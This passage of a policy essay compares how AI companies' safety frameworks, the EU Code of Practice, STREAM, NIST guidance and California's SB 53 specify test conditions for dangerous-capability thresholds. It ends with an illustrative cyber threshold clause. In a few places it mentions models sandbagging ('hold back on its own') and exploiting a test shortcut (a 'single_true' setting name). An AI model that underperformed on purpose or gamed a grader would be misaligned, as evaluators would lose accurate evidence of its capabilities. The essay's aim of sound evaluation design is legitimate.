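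In Active Site's 2025 trial, 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core tasks. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% to do so if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. A repeat with the same number of participants would be too small to distinguish these two rates, but it would probably detect a rise to 25%.

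## How safety frameworks, standards and laws specify test conditions

A success rate leads to extra safeguards only if someone has decided how to respond to it. AI companies decide this in their safety frameworks, while standards and laws mostly cover how companies test models and what they publish. For two teams to reach the same conclusion about a model, a document has to specify seven things: what to count (attempts, tasks or people), how much help the model gets, how many attempts it has, its computing budget, whether its safeguards are on, which cases testers may leave out, and how sure testers need to be. None of the documents below specifies all seven.

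### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly adds to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need strong safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too.

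OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the level or needs deeper study, and top management can accept or reject its recommendations. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no test score binds the company.

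The framework is more specific about elicitation. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and should treat the result as a lower bound. This guidance covers the safeguards and, loosely, the tools and computing budget, but not the number of attempts, the unit to count or which tasks testers may drop.

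OpenAI's framework asks for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI doesn't seem to have followed this rule in GPT-6 Astra's High biology tests, where it counted refusals as right answers.

The indicative thresholds appear in system cards, and OpenAI can change them between models. It chose thresholds for three new biology tests at the Critical level after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called the choice difficult and expects to revise its approach. The framework also has no rule for combining test results, such as how many of the four High biology tests a model must pass.

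A model counts as High for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 bugs, on a test with 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI says this was below the threshold, but the system card's text doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by several. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

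### How Astra met the Critical cyber wording

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

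Either wording excludes a success that relied on partial solution code, like o3's on OpenAI's simulated network. Other conditions are less clear.

| Wording | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| "many" systems | Are two enough, or must the model break into some share of those tested? |
| "all severity levels" | Does the model need exploits at every level, or only at the most severe? |
| "without human intervention" | May people choose the target or correct a mistake in the setup? |
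| "only a high level desired goal" | May the model also have source code and hacking tools? |

Neither condition specifies a success rate. A model that breaks into a browser once in a thousand attempts "can" do it, but whether that matters depends on the cost of the 999 failed attempts.

OpenAI gave no overall rate when it rated Astra as Critical. It relied on benchmarks, outside tests and its experts' trials on a browser and an operating system. The experts were not allowed to steer Astra's research, but they stepped in once to switch it from a less protected browser build to the official release. I wouldn't call that human intervention, because the experts had supplied the wrong build and didn't help with the new attack, but a strict reader could.

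Astra received source code, ready-made builds and research tools in addition to a goal. Any attacker could get the same things for open-source software, so this help doesn't weaken the result much. It would matter more for software whose code is secret.

"Many hardened systems" is the hardest part of the definition to match to the evidence. The experts tried two targets. Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into any fully hardened target. Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems: four of five runtimes (programs that run other programs), five of 14 file readers and one of three network filters. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable given how difficult the browser and operating system were, but it requires counting a few very hard targets as "many".

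When OpenAI announced its decision, it put the threshold in plainer words, saying Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". This condition is looser than "without human intervention", since it allows a person to guide some of the steps.

OpenAI changed the confidence it required within a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it tightened security on that basis. By 1 September, it believed that Astra had reached the level. Acting on the weaker finding was sensible, because stronger security takes time to build and a false alarm would mostly have caused delay.

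The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not state whether a "cannot rule out" finding is enough to trigger the halt. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 conditions. When those conditions were new, the essay *OpenAI rewrote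 its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months later.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used for each decision from "additional informational assessments". This makes it harder for the company to emphasise whichever test best fits its conclusion, especially if it decides which group each evaluation belongs to before seeing the scores.

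### Anthropic's early autonomy rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described a test for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The test would use tasks that take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

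Anthropic set a low bar of ten per cent for a single task because it assumed that somebody could probably improve a model with that success rate until it succeeded much more often. The large gains from better elicitation on InterCode-CTF support that assumption.

Suppose there are five tasks and two models, each with ten attempts per task.

| Model | Successes on each task | All-attempts rate | Tasks passed | Verdict |
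| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 3 of 5 | Reaches the threshold |
| B | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 2 of 5 | Below the threshold |

Model B succeeds almost seven times as often, but only Model A triggers the warning. This criterion is defensible for an early warning because Model A shows some ability on a wider range of tasks, though it would be a bad way to choose a model for work.

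Because one success is enough to pass a task, luck matters a lot. A model with a true success rate of 10% on all five tasks has a 65% chance of passing each one and a 77% chance of passing at least three, so the rule would miss it 23% of the time. A model with a true rate of 5% would reach the threshold 32% of the time. More tasks would separate the two models better. More attempts per task would also help if Anthropic kept the 10% requirement instead of accepting a single success.

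In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this rule with descriptions of dangerous abilities. A model would reach one threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The two-to-eight-hour tasks remained as a "checkpoint" at which Anthropic would look more closely. Anthropic put exact pass marks in the system cards instead, such as 50% on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified.

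Those tests also became too easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher. A survey can draw on months of experience with real work, which a short test cannot. But its denominator is a small group of employees who know how their answers would affect the company.

The third version of the policy, from the same month, puts more weight on regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how much risk its models pose, given both their abilities and their safeguards. Anthropic explained that models had often done too well on tests for it to rule out a danger, but the results had not shown that the danger was real. The new approach suits such evidence better than a rule based on one pass rate, but outsiders have less to check it against.

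### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for dangerous abilities. Its tests use lower "alert thresholds", which should warn the company when a model may reach one of those levels before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts for its ability to help human attackers.

An alert is a reason for more testing and preparation, so a false alarm does less harm than wrongly restricting a model. Google can therefore reasonably count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. In the Gemini 2.5 tests, the model had between five and 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on how complicated the challenge was.

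That range is wide enough to affect the result. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt solves a challenge 23% of the time with five attempts and 79% of the time with 30. A reader who sees only "6 of 12 hard challenges" can't tell how reliable the model is without knowing the number of attempts at each challenge. The framework doesn't fix this number, so Google could change how sensitive an alert is without changing the threshold.

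The levels have become harder to test. In February 2025, one cyber level required a model to cut the overall cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. By September, the corresponding level referred to enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what a safety policy should address, since it includes the number of attackers and what they would do. But a test can measure cost per success, while someone has to guess most of the inputs to expected harm.

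### European and American rules on testing and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could, for example by using extra computing, scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning. Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough computing for long runs and reruns, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

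This is a good rule for choosing conditions, but it doesn't specify which ones to use. Two companies with different assumptions about attackers could both follow it, and one could give its model a budget of 10 million tokens while the other allowed 100 million. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview finished at least one attack with 100 million tokens but none with 10 million.

The Code also calls for evaluations that are valid in the test setting, informative about the outside world and reproducible. It lists ways to achieve this, including using large enough samples, checking statistical power and inspecting transcripts. Companies have to define levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation, but the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

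Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so most of the detail stays private. Each report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal widespread faults but will miss many rarer ones. If a model cheated in 10% of attempts, five random samples would include at least one instance of cheating only 41% of the time.

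STREAM (2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developed with help from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to report the number of test items, the model version, the state of its safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. It also asks them to say what score would have changed their conclusion. This is especially useful because a score of 60% means little unless readers know whether 65% or 95% would have led to stronger safeguards.

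Several of the biology results would have been easier to interpret if their reports had followed STREAM. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a company can comply by fully describing a weak test.

NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, from January 2026, covers more than dangerous capability tests. It advises evaluators to choose the scaffold, tools and computing limits according to the question they want to answer, to review transcripts for bugs and cheating, and to qualify their conclusions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't use it to set danger thresholds. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies or regulators adopt it.

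California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

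SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and test conditions. A developer could probably satisfy the duty to summarise its results by publishing "0% on a simulated network" without the number of attempts. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so leaving out an important condition could in principle break it. It would be better to list the conditions companies must report than to wait for a dispute over what counts as misleading.

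| Condition | OpenAI's framework | EU Code | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit counted | Not fixed | Not fixed, but samples must be large enough | Report the number of items |
| Help given | No human intervention for one Critical cyber condition | Match realistic misusers | Report elicitation methods |
| Attempts | Not fixed | Repeated runs encouraged | Report the number of runs |
| Computing budget | Most capable settings | Enough for long runs and reruns | Report with elicitation |
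| Safeguards | Almost no safety refusals | Access to the least restricted version | Report their state |
| Excluded cases | Not fixed | Not fixed | Partly covered by the item count |
| Required confidence | Judgment based on all the evidence | A safety margin of no set size | Report the uncertainty |

OpenAI's response to the new laws shows how much those laws rely on companies' own definitions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document describes cyber risk in terms such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and that definition includes no success rate.

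### Numbers or descriptions

Numerical thresholds with fixed conditions are useful mainly because a company can't easily reinterpret them after seeing the result. If OpenAI had written in advance how many of its 2025 range scenarios a High model would solve, it would have had to change the rule openly when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them. Instead, it gave reasons why passing was not enough. Outsiders can spot a changed number more easily than they can judge whether those reasons are sound.

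Fixed test conditions also make models comparable. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Astra would exceed a threshold of "75% on CyScenarioBench" if the company counted scenarios solved at least once, but would fall below it if the company used the average success rate.

The usual objection is that tests go out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI has since retired those puzzles.

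If a test was hard enough to indicate danger, a model that scores 100% has crossed the threshold, and the rule has worked. Saturation becomes a problem when the test was only a rough proxy for the danger, as high-school puzzles are for real attacks, and every new model passes. Developers then need harder tests and a stated rule for replacing the old ones. Even a saturated test can help rule out danger, since a model that fails very easy tasks is unlikely to manage difficult ones.

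Manipulation by companies is a more serious worry, but written descriptions are no safer from it than numbers. A developer can distort a score by training on similar tasks, trying fewer scaffolds when it wants a low result, or dropping awkward cases. It can also argue about what "many" or "hardened" means in a written description. A model might even hold back on its own, which would mislead both expert judges and grading software. Private tasks and outside testers would reduce most of these problems under either approach.

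Anyone setting a threshold would also have to fix the test conditions as well as choose a percentage, which means anticipating changes to the benchmarks. OpenAI's account of Astra's tests describes several such changes.

- The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used has 869 challenges, compared with the 898 in the original paper, and keeps the model offline.
- OpenAI updated its scoring for ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly.
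- On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably identify the cause of a crash, so it improved the grading.
- On an older protein-binding test, some trial versions of the model worked out that exactly one answer was right because a setting's name included "single_true". The testers had meant to keep this from them.

Numbers are still useful, but these problems mean that a threshold should name the version of the test and the grader, and that testers should report old and new scores together after a correction.

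The best argument for descriptions is that nobody can choose the right number for an ability that no model has yet shown. If OpenAI had decided in 2025 that breaking into "many" systems meant at least half of those tested, Astra would have stayed below Critical, because it succeeded on 45% of the internal targets and 38% of Irregular's challenges. With a description, OpenAI could give appropriate weight to the fact that Astra could break into a released browser.

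I think numerical thresholds and expert judgment work best together, with experts able to add safeguards but not waive them. A model that reaches the threshold gets the safeguards automatically. If it stays below, experts can still require them because of other evidence. An outdated test would then cause unnecessary safeguards, which is a real drawback, but it could not by itself clear a dangerous model.

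This would also fit the safety cases that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a long-term aim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The numerical test could be one part of that argument, and readers could see which other evidence the conclusion relies on.

### A sample clause

The clause below applies to a cyber threshold for breaking into hardened company networks from a foothold. The numbers are illustrative. A developer must treat the model as Critical unless it stays below the limit in item 8.

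1. Targets: the test uses 20 private networks, each hardened to a published standard, with automated defences running and no security staff responding. The testers fix the list before they see any results. For each network, a person or another model must already have shown, under the same limits, that a break-in is possible.
2. Unit: the model "takes" a network if it copies a named file from a protected server in at least one of ten fresh attempts.
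3. Help: the model gets a one-sentence goal, control of one office computer, standard tools and an offline library of public documents. It gets no plan, no location of a flaw, no exploit code and no human help once it has started.
4. Budget: each attempt may use up to $1,000 of computing at public prices and 100 hours. Testers use the scaffold that did best on separate practice networks.
5. Safeguards: the testers use a helpful-only version with all filters off.
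6. Shortcuts: a route that could exist in a real network counts as a success. If a route exists only because of the testing software, the testers close it and rerun all ten attempts.
7. Missing results: testers rerun refused or interrupted attempts up to twice. If an attempt still has no result and no other attempt took the network, that network counts as taken.
8. Confidence: the upper end of an exact one-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of networks taken must be below 25%.
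9. Other evidence: a result below the limit doesn't prevent a Critical rating on other grounds. No other evidence can overrule a result at or above the limit.

With 20 networks, the upper end of the interval is 13.9% if the model takes none, 21.6% if it takes one and 28.3% if it takes two. A model is therefore rated Critical if it takes two or more networks.

The interval treats networks as the unit, which avoids the problem with Zero Energy's 12 successes on a single network.

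Now suppose two models take the test. Both break into one network.

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks taken | 1 | 1 |
| Networks where all ten attempts failed | 19 | 17 |
| Networks with unresolved refusals and no success | 0 | 2 |
| Rate over networks with full results | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 18 (5.6%) |
| Count under the clause | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Upper end of the interval | 21.6% | 34.4% |
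| Verdict | Not Critical on this test | Critical |

Model C also found a password in the testing software's logs on one of the 19 networks. The testers removed the logs and reran all ten attempts, and every one failed. If they had counted the shortcut as a success, Model C would have taken two networks and been rated Critical because of a mistake in the test setup that no real company could make.

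Model D's developer tested a version that still refused some requests and refused repeatedly on two networks. If the developer reported only the networks with full results, the two models would look almost equally safe. The clause treats Model D as Critical because nobody knows what it would have done on the two networks where it kept refusing. The developer can fix this by training a better helpful-only version and rerunning the test, so the clause gives it a reason to do the elicitation properly.

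The rule is deliberately cautious. A model that would take 25% of networks like these has only a 2.4% chance of staying below the limit, but a model that would take just 5% of them has a 26% chance of an unnecessary Critical rating. If the test used 40 networks and allowed a model to take up to five, the second model's chance of an unnecessary Critical rating would fall to about 1%, while the first model's chance of staying below the limit would rise to 4.3%.

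Computing for 20 networks would cost at most $200,000 before any reruns, which a frontier developer could afford. Building the networks would probably cost much more, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy alone. It would make sense for a public body to build one private set and test every company's models on it, replacing networks as their details leak or their defences become outdated.
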